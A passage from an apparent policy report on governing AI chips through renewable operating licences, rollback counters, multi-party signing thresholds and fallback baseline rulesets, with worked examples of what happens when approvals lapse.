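An expiry can also cut computers off from the service that would normally deliver the fix. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027*, published in October 2026, warns that certificates for the Windows Update service will expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Computers that have not installed a recent enough update by then will lose access to the service. Their owners will have to download the update manually from a separate Microsoft site or use their organization's management tools. Computers running unsupported versions of Windows will need a newer version.

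### A missed renewal on a governed chip

Mozilla and Google each let a certificate lapse, although both are capable companies that had years of notice and strong reasons to keep their products working. Approvers of chip rules could make the same mistake. It is harder to judge how often they would, because successful renewals rarely make the news.

Requiring every approver to sign makes an accidental lapse more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of A, B and C has a 1% chance of missing any one renewal, independently of the others. If all three must sign, the chance that a renewal fails is 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%. With four renewals a year, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. If two signatures are enough, a renewal fails only when at least two approvers miss it, and the yearly chance falls to about 0.1%. The approvers could reduce the risk by signing each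 new ruleset a month before the old one lapses, which would leave time to correct a mistake.

The chip would also have to remain repairable after its ruleset expired. Under TUF, a device ignores the expiry date of its stored root file when it starts looking for updates, because it is about to fetch a newer one and a failed update should never leave it unable to recover. A governed chip could likewise stop all ordinary work at expiry but still accept a new ruleset with valid signatures. If it needed a working network connection or an unexpired certificate to receive that ruleset, it could get stuck, like a Chromecast after a factory reset.

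In all of these cases, the company that controlled the signatures wanted its customers' devices to work. Mozilla sent an engineer to fetch a key that evening, and Google rewrote the firmware of products that had been on sale a decade earlier. The recovery times of nine hours and 11 days therefore don't show how long a lapse would last if an approver deliberately withheld a signature, as one could under later proposals that require several states to renew a ruleset. The chip could not distinguish the two situations, because it can detect only that no valid file has arrived.

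## January to May 2024: AI chips that need renewed licences

In January 2024, two American reports proposed AI chips that would stop on purpose if nobody renewed their operating licences.

Both reports started from export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022, and the agency that runs the controls later asked for technical ways to support them. On 8 January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They warned that smugglers were already getting AI chips past the controls, and proposed a security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where required, an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator.

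Under the firmware condition, owners would have "no choice but to update" when somebody found and fixed a flaw. The licence condition would allow a regulator to cut off an individual owner. CNAS gives the examples of an owner who obtained a chip in breach of export rules and one who refuses to take part in a legally required verification.

Ten days later RAND, an American research organization, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, who were looking for technical features that might exempt a chip from the export controls. They called their version offline licensing. The chip needs no permanent network connection, and its owner can fetch a licence as an ordinary file and carry it to the chip.

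Commercial versions of the idea already exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. A customer who doesn't pay goes without those functions, whereas an AI chip without an operating licence might do no work at all.

### What the licence counts

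RAND's mechanism has three parts, as O'Gara and colleagues summarize it. The licence grants an amount of work, a meter counts the work done, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory, among other things. The choice affects which users run out first. A meter on the links between chips would mostly affect work spread across many chips, such as a large training run, while a meter on energy would affect any heavy use. AI chips already count many of these quantities for debugging, but users can reset the existing counters, so a licence would need a meter they cannot reset.

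That spring, Petrie turned the idea into a specific design, the one that relies on the H100's rollback protection. The design counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. Every AI chip can count them, and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. The count doesn't show what the chip is computing, but Petrie wanted only to switch whole chips on or off and left finer control to a later version.

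This design was attractive because it could be deployed quickly. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. Petrie thought that a team could write a robust firmware version in about six months and that chip makers could deploy it within a year, including on chips they had already sold. However, owners of those chips would first have to install it, and chips without licensing firmware have no licence deadline to force them to do so. Petrie suggested requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases.

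### How a chip checks a licence

Suppose the company in the running example owns one of Petrie's chips, with the ID 4821, which has already used licences 1 to 6. After the next licence arrives, the chip completes secure boot, then looks in its permanent memory for a licence and makes four checks.

| Field | Example | What the chip requires |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | 4821 | The same as its own ID |
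| Licence number | 7 | Larger than 6, the highest number it has used |
| Allowance | 10^15 clock cycles | A reasonable amount, for example not negative |
| Signature | Made with the regulator's private key | Matches both the licence's content and the regulator's public key |

The device check stops the company from running thousands of chips on one licence, as long as it cannot change their IDs. The allowance check rejects negative numbers, which some programs would misread as very large positive ones. The signature check stops the company from writing its own licences.

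If the licence passes, the chip stores 7 as the highest number used. It then adds 10^15 to its meter and starts computing. The meter falls by one with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and stays halted until one arrives.

The chip has to record the licence before it adds the allowance. Otherwise, an owner who blocked the recording could use the allowance and then load the same licence again. An owner could conceivably block it, because writing a permanent bit can require a high voltage from outside the protected circuit.

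Petrie keeps the regulator's public key inside the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from the owner. The manufacturer could still replace that key or remove the licence check in a later firmware release. Petrie thinks manufacturers should probably not decide who gets a licence, since they have a commercial interest in the decision, but this arrangement leaves them with ultimate control over it.

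An owner with physical access might tamper with the wires that feed the meter, run work in a way that avoids the comparison with the allowance, or disable the halt. As partial defences, Petrie suggests tying the comparison to operations that the chip must perform often, and comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed removing such "single points of failure" by building many copies of the check into the chip's logic.

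### Why licence numbers must only rise

Storing only the highest licence number the chip has used takes less space than keeping a growing list of every used licence, and it works just as well as long as the number never falls. If the company could reset the number from 6 to 0, it could reuse licences 1 to 6 as often as it liked. Petrie therefore recommends the same kind of one-way counter that protects against firmware rollback.

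The chip must reject a licence whose number equals the stored one, or the company could reload the same licence forever. This rule is stricter than the one for firmware, where the chip accepts a version equal to the stored number.

The company must also use its licences in order under this rule. If it loads licence 9 first, licences 7 and 8 will no longer work.

### Few fuses, long licences

Petrie suggests keeping the licence counter in a chip's few unused fuses. In the simplest scheme, which O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip burns one fuse for each licence it activates, so the number of unused fuses limits how many licences the chip can ever use.

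A chip running at 1.7 GHz goes through 1.7 × 10^9 cycles a second, so a licence for 10^15 cycles, the amount in Petrie's example, lasts about 6.8 days. With 64 spare fuses, the chip could use 64 of these licences, which would last about 436 days in total. After that it could accept no more, because it would have no fuses left to record them.

For the chip to run constantly for five years, each of the 64 licences must cover 28.5 days, or about 4.2 × 10^15 cycles. If the authority refused a new licence just after the company had loaded one, the company could keep working for those 28.5 days. The table gives this delay for different numbers of fuses, and the work 16,000 H100s could do in that time at the peak speed used earlier.

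| Spare fuses | Length of each licence over five years | Operations possible before the chips stop |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 114 days | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 64 | 28.5 days | 7.9 × 10^25 |
| 256 | 7.1 days | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 1,826 | 1 day | 2.8 × 10^24 |

With 64 fuses, the company could complete almost four-fifths of a training run at the 10^26 cap after the authority decided to stop it, or three whole runs with 16 fuses. Daily licences would shorten the delay to a day but would need far more fuses than Petrie expects to find on existing chips. The 2025 paper estimates that they would need about 2,000 permanent bits, which a designer could include in a new chip.

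These figures assume that the chip never loses power. In Petrie's design, a chip loses the unused part of its allowance when it switches off, because an owner could restore an old copy of any record kept in ordinary flash memory. Each restart therefore requires a new licence and uses another fuse. A chip with 64 fuses that lost power halfway through every 28.5-day licence would run out of fuses in two and a half years.

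O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the meter's value in protected memory, with a capacitor that supplies enough power to copy the latest value as the chip shuts down. Without the capacitor, the chip could save the value once an hour. It would then have to deduct a full hour at every restart, because otherwise an owner could cut the power just before each save and the chip would never count that use.

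Petrie also describes a way to do without the record. At start-up, the chip generates a request containing random data. The owner forwards the request to the regulator, whose signed reply is valid for that request alone, so the chip does not need to store which replies it has used. The regulator could then make licences as short as it liked, but the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart as well as at every renewal.

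### Saved licences

A rising counter stops the company from using a licence twice, but the company can still save unused licences. If it holds licences 8, 9 and 10, all three remain valid after the regulator stops issuing new ones.

Petrie would ideally let a chip store several licences so that its work does not stop whenever one runs out. If the regulator issued three 28.5-day licences at a time, a company that had just received them could keep running its chips for 85.5 days after the regulator refused to issue more. The company could also leave some chips idle for a year while collecting licences for them. Each idle chip would then have about twelve in reserve, enough for more than eleven months of constant use. The company could not transfer these licences to its busy chips because each licence is valid for only one chip.

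Petrie's remedy is for the regulator to require an attestation that the chip has used number 7 before issuing number 8. An idle chip could then save only one licence. But a busy chip could receive number 8 as soon as it had loaded number 7, so it might still run for up to 57 days after a refusal. The regulator could shorten this period by waiting until number 7 had nearly run out, but it would risk interrupting a company it did not want to stop.

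O'Gara and colleagues propose adding a real-time clock so that the chip could also reject a licence after a set date. Saved licences would then be useless after that date, unless the owner could slow the clock down, for example by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. Petrie's cycle count does not need a trustworthy real-time clock, but it limits how much a chip can do and sets no date by which the chip must stop.

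### Why an off-switch has to work by lapse

Petrie and colleagues regard withholding a licence renewal as the only reliable way to switch off a chip, because the owner could block a signed order to halt. Such an order would be more direct. It could take effect in seconds and would not require the regulator to keep renewing licences.

When the regulator is content for the company to continue, it sends nothing to the chip. The chip also receives nothing if the regulator sends an order to halt and the company discards it before it arrives. The chip has to behave the same way in both cases, so if it keeps running when the regulator is content, it will also keep running when the company has blocked the order.

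Signing the order would not help, because the chip can only check signatures on messages it receives. The regulator could ask the chip for confirmation that it had stopped, and would notice if none came, but the chip would still be running.

The regulator can stop the chip in the second situation only if the chip stops in both situations when it receives no message. The regulator then has to send regular messages to every chip it wants to keep working, and an owner who blocks them stops only their own chips. Petrie (2025) calls this a "deadman's switch", like the control that stops a train if the driver lets go. Petrie adds that smuggled chips may be in unknown places, shielded and offline, where no order could reach them.

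The argument is sound for an owner determined to keep going, which is the case that matters most for enforcement. An order to halt would often work on a careless or cooperative owner, and much faster than a 28.5-day licence, so a regulator could use both orders and licences.

Making chips stop when their licences lapse also makes lawful owners depend on the regulator. If the connection to the regulator fails for long enough, their chips stop, and if someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop for good. Petrie recommends making licences last for days, to allow time to find another way to renew them, and keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places.

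### Power without new rules

A licence in Petrie's design contains no rule about what the chip may compute. A new licence does not change any ruleset the chip may have. But whoever signs the licences can stop the chip for any reason.

The conditions for renewal are set outside the chip, so the regulator can change them without updating the firmware. Petrie suggests that an application might include the chip's owner, purpose and location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "controllable pause button" and proposes letting a national regulator or treaty body decide on renewals based on current risk levels, legal status or compliance with safety protocols. A regulator could also demand a copy of the company's newest model before signing licence 8.

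The power to withhold licences gets around any limit on what an update may contain. Suppose a company's chips would reject any ruleset stricter than their current one. If the authority that issued the rulesets also issued the chips' licences, it could threaten to let the licences expire unless the company agreed to a lower cap. If the company refused, its chips would stop working even though their ruleset had not changed.

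CNAS says that governing chips in this way does not require secret monitoring or insecure "back doors", and the licence itself transmits nothing about the owner's work. But a regulator that can refuse renewal can still get information by making it a condition of the next licence, as in CNAS's own example of an owner who refuses a legally required verification.

Petrie and colleagues classify licences as discretionary enforcement. A licence can single out one device, whereas a ruleset would generally be the same for everyone, so whoever sets it could not easily use it against one owner. They consider this feature of licences useful when an owner has done something that a chip cannot detect, such as breaking a regulation, but they also look for ways to limit the power. Licences might be required only for particular actions, such as very large training runs, so that a refusal would not stop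 other work. A baseline ruleset could also keep some basic computing available after a general licence lapsed.

They would also like authorities to be able to prove how they have used their discretion. A company can prove that it received a licence by producing it, but it is harder to prove that nobody issued one. Such proof would be valuable between states, because one government could then show another that a chip was out of use even if the other government could not inspect it.

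### Several signers

The main proposal for sharing this power is to require more than one signature on each licence. Petrie recommends this in a 2024 design as a defence against theft, because chip owners could write themselves unlimited licences if the regulator's private key leaked. Several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, would have to sign each licence. Petrie and colleagues extend the idea to governments, all or a majority of which might have to sign "to ensure international accountability". They also mention the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of a set of governments is enough.

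These arrangements affect the owner very differently. When k of n signers must approve, a higher k makes a harmful update harder to impose but a licence easier to withhold, because n − k + 1 signers can stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. The numbers for A, B and C are as follows.

| Signatures needed on a licence | Refusals that stop the chip | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
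| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

The first row best protects the company from an arbitrary refusal, because A, B and C would all have to refuse it a licence. But any one of them could keep a chip running that the other two wanted to stop, and a thief would need only one key. In the last row, no government can exempt its own companies, but each can veto any chip's licence. Petrie's two-thirds is the middle row, which tolerates one stolen key and one hostile signer. Any two of the three could still agree to stop the company's chips, for any reason.

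The same authority might therefore want different thresholds for its two powers, perhaps three signatures to change the rules and only one or two to renew a licence. O'Gara and colleagues consider who should issue licences to be mainly a policy question, and they list systems that let several parties issue them together as a subject for further research.

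## August 2024 to February 2025: compulsory updates with a permanent fallback

Petrie's licences of May 2024 could stop a chip but not give it new rules. In August 2024, two flexHEG documents tied licences to rulesets, so a chip would keep working only while its owner kept accepting updates.

The short memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), which had asked for "maximum flexibility", proposed firmware that several parties would approve jointly and renew through "periodic broadcast updates". It argued that the chip itself should block forbidden uses of AI, because punishment might come too late if such a use had already caused a catastrophe. The memo predicted that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but Ansari still found no working prototype in 2026.

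The other, a much fuller interim report, was by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposed that chips accept new firmware only if a quorum (k of n named parties) had signed it. A chip would also stop working unless its owner installed an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. The approvers could shorten the interval in an emergency or lengthen it once the firmware had proved stable.

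### How a licence makes an update compulsory

The interim report also describes a way to enforce updates through licences. Each licence names a minimum firmware version, and a chip works only if its licence has not expired and its firmware is at least that version. When the approvers don't want to change anything, they can sign another licence with the same minimum and leave the firmware as it is.

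Suppose the company's chips run version 8, which caps training at 10^26 operations. Their three-month licence began on 1 January 2027 and has m = 8. On 10 January the approvers sign version 9, which lowers the cap to 10^25. Every licence they issue from then on has m = 9.

| What the company does | What happens to its chips |
|---|---|
| Installs version 9 and loads a new licence | They run under the lower cap |
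| Keeps version 8 and loads a new licence | They stop, because 8 is less than 9 |
| Keeps version 8 and loads no new licence | They run under the old cap until 1 April, then stop |
| Installs version 9 and later tries to return to version 8 | The rollback counter blocks version 8 |

The minimum version applies even to owners who install no updates, whom the rollback counter doesn't affect, because the chips need a licence whatever software they run. The approvers can also reverse it more easily than the counter. If they regret version 9, they can issue licences with m = 8 again, and any chip that never installed version 9 can carry on as before. A chip that did install it still has its counter at 9, so it can return to the old rules only if they are reissued under a new version number.

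Shorter licences would bring new rules into force sooner but would need to be delivered more often. For data centres that keep their chips off the internet, Petrie and colleagues suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a link that physically allows data in but not out.

### The fear of ever more intrusive rules

The researchers called it "an important problem" that users might have to install arbitrarily restrictive rules in future, and warned that forced updates could work as a ratchet, gradually tightening towards "arbitrarily intrusive rules". For example, version 10 might require a company to report where its chips are, version 11 the size of each model, and version 12 what its customers ask. The company might find each step too small to justify losing a data centre.

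The firmware's source code would be public, and an owner could compile an update from it, so the approvers would find it hard to hide a reporting rule. But the owner would still have to install the update or let its chips lock.

Petrie and colleagues propose that the quorum belong to an international process that approves only rules necessary for international security. They also suggest that governments could set legal or even constitutional limits on the rules, and that the mechanism should go into powerful data-centre chips, never personal devices. They argue that a determined government could get similar control by ordinary means, by letting only licensed cloud companies buy AI chips and ordering them to monitor their customers. That is true, but the government would then depend on the continuing cooperation of many companies and their staff, whereas a forced update would need only a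 few signatures.

None of this helps an owner if the quorum itself demands too much, so the interim report proposes that chips "irrevocably accept a roll-back" to a minimal baseline ruleset. The company could then reject version 12 and still use its chips, with limits on what the chips could do together. Petrie and colleagues later compared the baseline to a "bill of rights" for computing.

### Small clusters

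The simplest baseline has one rule, a maximum cluster size. A cluster is a group of chips connected closely enough to work on one task. The owner may run anything on a cluster within that limit, without describing the work to the guarantee processor or reporting it to anyone.

The interim report adapts this from an idea in RAND's January 2024 report, and Petrie and Aarne supply a procedure for setting up the encrypted links. Together they would work roughly like this:

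1. By default, each chip exchanges data with other chips only very slowly.
2. The owner names the chips that should form a cluster.
3. The guarantee processors confirm that they all have the same list, and add up the chips' computing speeds. If the total is over the limit, they do not form the cluster.
4. Each guarantee processor creates a random key for encrypting the data it sends, and gives that key only to the chips on the list.
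5. Data then moves at full speed inside the cluster, where every chip can decrypt it. Traffic with the outside stays slow.

In step 4, each guarantee processor needs the public keys of the other chips so that it can send them its own key safely. Petrie and Aarne say the processor can either get these keys from an outside authority, which also approves the cluster, or look them up in a locally stored table. A permanent baseline would need the local table, because an authority that had to approve each cluster could block every cluster by not answering.

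The next table shows how a size limit would affect the company's 16,000 H100s, each running at the peak speed used earlier, 2 × 10^15 operations a second.

| Chips per cluster | Number of clusters | Operations per cluster in 90 days | Time for one cluster to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 198 years |
| 64 | 250 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 25 years |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 19 months |
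| 16,000 | 1 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 36 days |

In every row, the company can do the same total amount of arithmetic and loses only the ability to put all of it into one model. With clusters of 64 chips, it could still serve customers from 250 copies of a model that fits on one cluster.

This only works if the clusters cannot cooperate, which is why the baseline also limits outside bandwidth. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting that limit as an average over several days, so that an owner can quickly load data at the start of a job and collect the results at the end. For example, a hypothetical average of one megabyte a second over five days allows 432 gigabytes. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored in two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so the company could load it at full speed. Training it across all 250 clusters in the usual way, however, would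 require each cluster to exchange about 200 gigabytes at every step. The allowance would cover two steps every five days, and a large training run takes many thousands of steps. An H100's fast links, at 900 gigabytes a second, can move 200 gigabytes in under a quarter of a second.

Backups could be an exception. A cluster could send them out at full speed if it encrypted them so that only the same cluster could read them. Without that encryption, the company could label a half-trained model as a backup and pass it to the next cluster.

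Some kinds of AI need less communication. A mixture of experts is a system of several networks, each trained for particular inputs. Petrie and colleagues concede that a developer could train these networks on separate clusters without the chips detecting the connection. They expect smaller networks to make the whole system less capable, so the limit would still have some effect if its designers allowed for this.

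### Workloads approved for ever

A second kind of baseline permits specific workloads at any scale. An authority examines a workload, such as a particular model running with particular safeguards, and signs it as safe. Under the interim report, a chip could lift the cluster limits while running that workload. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues made the approval irrevocable and extended the idea to non-AI workloads, such as commonly used simulations.

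This could protect much of the company's ordinary business. If the authorities had approved the model it sells to customers, the company could keep running that model on clusters of any size after A, B and C had all stopped signing licences. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips meant for running finished models might never have a licence, with owners applying for one only if they wanted to develop something new.

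The protection would become less useful over time, though, because a signature covers only one exact file. An improved model would need a new approval, and the company's permanently approved model would fall behind competitors' newer ones.

An authority could also approve something by mistake. Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not discover a model's full potential for misuse until long after its release, when nobody could withdraw the permission. They add that states able to approve their own workloads could undermine an international ruleset. The chip must also keep accepting the authority's public key for old approvals to work, so anyone who stole the matching private key could approve any workload. Replacing the key would also cancel the genuine approvals, unless the chip had another way to tell which signatures came before the theft.

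### An exception to rollback protection

An ordinary governed chip would reject its own baseline. If the baseline is version 1 and the company has since installed version 9, the rollback counter is at 9 and blocks version 1. The licence check also blocks it, because m is 9, and so does the expiry date if the company has run out of licences.

The approvers could sign the baseline again as version 10. But they could also decline to, and an owner needs the baseline most when the approvers are being difficult. The exception therefore has to be part of the chip from the start. One way to write it is that the chip runs a file with valid signatures if either

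- its version is at least the counter, and the chip has a current licence whose minimum version it meets, or
- its hash matches the baseline's hash, which the manufacturer stored in permanent memory.

The second condition does not depend on a counter, licence or date, so the approvers have nothing to withhold. It also has to sit in code that no update can change, or version 9 could delete it. Petrie and Aarne note that any promise about future updates needs "unmodifiable structure in the guarantee logic". The chip only has to compare two hashes, which is much less demanding than evaluating the content of every future ruleset, as Dalrymple wants. But the baseline would need more than its own file to work. For example, an update that erased the table of public keys would leave the baseline in place but prevent chips from forming even a small cluster.

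Rollback protection blocks old software because it has known flaws, and the exception restores that risk for one version. An intruder who gained control of the company's chips could switch them to the baseline and use any flaw in it to steal a model. Android phones reduce a similar risk by erasing the owner's data when the owner unlocks the bootloader, and a governed chip could likewise erase its stored keys before starting the baseline.

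The company might also use the baseline to hide part of a training run. It could do some of the work in small clusters, where nothing counts towards the cap, then return to the full ruleset and load the result as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips under a cap either require an auditor to confirm where unexplained outside data came from, or delay that data, perhaps for three months. Results from a baseline cluster would need the same treatment.

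### What a chip should do when its approval lapses

Falling back to a baseline is one of several things a chip could do when its ruleset or licence runs out. The choice matters because approvals lapse by accident as well as on purpose.

Computer security has an old principle for such cases, which is that a system should deny access unless a rule allows it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, called this "fail-safe defaults" and justified it partly by how mistakes get noticed. If a system wrongly denies access, a legitimate user soon complains and somebody corrects it, but if it wrongly allows access, nobody may notice.

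That reasoning carries over quite well to governed chips. A company whose 16,000 chips stopped by mistake would report it within minutes, but the approvers might never hear about chips that wrongly kept running. But the principle does not settle who should bear the cost. Saltzer and Schroeder were mainly concerned with protecting stored information from people who had no right to it. On a governed chip, the default denies owners the use of their own equipment, which may ruin the company even though it is safe for the approvers.

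| When approval lapses, the chip... | Whom this favours |
|---|---|
| stops | Approvers who want control over every use |
| slows down | Approvers who want to delay large projects but spare other work |
| falls back to the baseline | Owners who work on a small scale or run approved models |
| keeps its last ruleset | Owners who prefer the old rules to the new ones |
| drops all restrictions | Owners who want no rules, and any approver who agrees with them |

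**Stopping.** This gives the approvers the most leverage and does the most damage if they miss a renewal, though a late licence would start the chips again. The memo also discusses a harsher response to a loss of power, in which a circuit that needs electricity would hold back the chip's self-destruct charge, so a dead battery would set it off. That would defeat an intruder who cut the power to disable the sensors, but it would also destroy the chips of an owner who neglected the batteries.

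**Slowing down.** *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, published in July 2026 by a team at Princeton University, explores ways to slow AI chips instead of shutting them down. The paper objects that a shutdown also halts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. Its concern is AI systems that misbehave, but both objections also apply to shutdowns triggered by lapsed approvals.

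The team simulated an A100, an older Nvidia accelerator, and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran language models, which first process the user's prompt and then generate the answer piece by piece. Cutting a shared on-chip memory to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by 80% and answer generation by only 3%. Making the same memory take eight times as long to respond slowed generation by 80% and prompt processing by 3%. The team also tested six other programs, including scientific and graphics work. Most lost far less speed under the memory restrictions, whereas switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. The controls needed very little extra circuitry, and the slowest took about 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a ten-thousandth of a second, to take full effect.

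The Princeton design slows the chip when it receives a trusted signal, but an owner could block that signal just as they could block an order to halt. To slow a chip whose approval has lapsed, a designer would have to make slow running the default and let a valid licence lift the restriction.

A slower chip is also a weak limit on training. If the company's chips ran at a fifth of their speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about six months instead of 36 days, but 80,000 of the slowed chips could still finish it in 36 days. The team measured the slowdown when running finished models, so training might slow by a different amount. A limit on cluster size can rule out a forbidden project, which slower chips only make more expensive.

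**Falling back to the baseline.** Most owners would lose little under a generous baseline, but a developer of frontier models would lose its main activity. Aarne and Petrie think the same holds for states. If the baseline covered most uses other than research and development, a state would find it less alarming to give up its veto over new rules, since it could revert to the baseline if it disliked them. But Aarne and Petrie expect major states would still not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

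A chip could keep its last ruleset after the update deadline, much as Microsoft's 2011 certificates worked when they expired. This does the least harm after an accident, but it benefits owners who block updates. Aarne and Petrie consider replacing the deadline with attestation and some form of retaliation against owners who stay on an old version. That could be enough between governments that can hurt one another, but it would not deter a smuggler whose chips attest to nobody.

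**Dropping all restrictions** suits binding commitments, which owners impose on themselves for a set period. Petrie and colleagues suggest that participants promise to renew some time before the period ends, so that the others have warning if one of them plans to leave. For rules imposed from outside, the same default would release every chip after one missed renewal, and refusing to sign would become a way to abolish the rules.

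### Too high, too low and beyond repair

Petrie and Aarne note that the baseline is hard to set, because allowing too much limits what the rules can achieve and allowing too little is almost the same as having no baseline. If the baseline allowed clusters of 1,000 chips, the company could ignore a new cap of 10^25 operations, because one cluster would exceed it in about two months. If it allowed only clusters of eight, the company could keep some small services running but might have to give up its largest models, so the approvers could still force almost any rule on it by threatening to let its licences lapse.

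Petrie and colleagues suggest two ways to set the limit. One is to identify the amount of training that seems dangerous and keep clusters too small to reach it, even if someone used many of them together. The other is to base the limit on the ungoverned chips already in the world, since there is little point in forbidding governed clusters of a size that anyone can build from ungoverned chips.

Either calculation can go out of date while the permanent limit stays the same. Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing, so the interim report advises setting the limit conservatively. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, then in six to seven years a cluster of 64 could achieve with 90 days of computing, or 10^24 operations, what takes 10^26 today. The same cluster would also be weak compared with newer hardware, so the baseline could become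 both more dangerous to the public and less useful to the owner. The approvers could raise the limit later without breaking their promise, but if they could also lower it, the baseline would no longer be permanent.

The hardest objection concerns bugs in the baseline. If version 9 has a flaw that lets owners exceed the cap, the approvers can release version 10 and name it in every new licence, and within three months no chip can run version 9. They cannot force out a flawed baseline this way, because the baseline needs no licence. Suppose the code that limits outside bandwidth fails to count one type of message. The company could use those messages to link its 250 clusters and train as if there were no rules. The approvers could publish a corrected baseline, but as Petrie and Aarne point out, the repair would depend on users' cooperation, and an owner who was exploiting the flaw would have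 no reason to install it. An owner who worried more about thieves than about the approvers might install it. New chips could come with the corrected version, but old chips without it would keep the flaw for as long as they worked.

The researchers grew more doubtful about the baseline. In 2024 the interim report presented it as one of several ways the danger of forced updates "could likely be addressed". By 2025 Petrie and colleagues were calling baseline rulesets "technically very challenging", because nobody could reliably fix bugs in them later, and Aarne and Petrie thought the rulesets would have to wait for later generations of the technology. Early governed chips might therefore have forced updates without the fallback meant to make those updates tolerable.

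### Leaving outdated chips behind

The interim report also contains a softer option that needs no deadline or baseline. Owners could keep any version they liked, but updated chips would not work with chips running an older version than their own, and might also withhold the newest models from them. A chip would prove its version by attestation, and one that could not would count as outdated.

Aarne and Petrie use the same idea for a narrower purpose. Chips used for research could send advanced models only to chips whose firmware enforces the models' conditions of use. The owner of a chip with older firmware could choose not to update and go without the models.

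Under this scheme, the approvers could not stop anyone's chips by withholding a signature. An owner who refused version 9 would lose access to other people's chips and models but keep full use of their own. This would put real pressure on a small firm that rents extra capacity or runs other people's models.

It would put much less pressure on the company in the example. The company trains its own models, and all 16,000 of its chips run version 8, so they would keep working together. The pressure would grow only when the company wanted to add new chips that came with version 9 and would not work with the old ones. So the developers best able to ignore the scheme are the ones a cap on training is meant to restrain. Petrie and colleagues say it is unclear whether the incentive would be strong enough to keep the system effective.

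## 2025: rulesets that lapse unless several states renew them

Under the 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues, k of n parties must approve an "update (or lack of update)" every few months. If they can't agree, nobody gets a valid file and the chips stop. That is a serious risk when the parties are rival states.

Aarne and Petrie addressed this problem in their report on international security, dated April 2025 and published that June. The running example follows the basic configuration in an appendix to the report, where every approver must sign a new ruleset and the ruleset's file specifies how long it lasts. A smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can instead extend the current ruleset's lifetime without changing it.

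Changing the rules therefore requires everyone's consent, but keeping them requires only some of the approvers.

### Agreement, deadlock and extension

Suppose A, B and C have signed version 8, which caps training at 10^26 operations and expires on 1 April 2027. Two signatures are enough to extend it. In March the three states meet to decide what comes next.

| What they sign before 1 April | What the company's chips do from 1 April |
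|---|---|
| All three sign version 9, with a cap of 10^25 | Run under the new cap until 1 July |
| A and B sign an extension of version 8, and C refuses | Run under the old cap until 1 July |
| Only A signs the extension | Lock |
| Each wants a different cap, and nobody signs anything | Lock |

Without the option to extend, any disagreement would lead to the outcome in the last row, which locks every governed chip in every country. Aarne and Petrie warn that approvers could use this threat to extract excessive concessions. For example, C might refuse to sign anything until A shared its AI technology. The threat would be most credible if C had few governed chips, because it would lose least from a shutdown. If A and B can extend version 8 together, C's refusal only prevents a change.

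Extensions also strengthen any state that likes the current rules. If B is content with a cap of 10^26, it can veto every new ruleset and keep version 8 in force as long as one other state agrees to an extension every three months. The limited lifetime makes owners install new rules, but approvers can still extend old ones without reconsidering them.

### How many signatures an extension should need

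Aarne and Petrie consider letting a single approver extend a ruleset, or requiring a majority. They warn of secret extensions if too few approvers are required and of hostage-taking if too many are. The following arithmetic, which is not in their report, shows how closely the two dangers are linked.

Let m be the number of signatures that an extension needs (no longer the minimum version, as in the 2024 licences). As with operating licences, n − m + 1 refusers can let the ruleset lapse, because they leave only m − 1 approvers to sign. Meanwhile, any m approvers can sign an extension without telling the others. They can then keep the old rules on their own chips after everyone has agreed to replace them. Adding the sizes of the two groups gives

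(n − m + 1) + m = n + 1.

Requiring one more signature means that a secret extension needs one more conspirator and a hold-up needs one fewer, so the total does not depend on m.

| Approvers (n) | Signatures to extend (m) | Refusers who can let the ruleset lapse | Signers who can secretly extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
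| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

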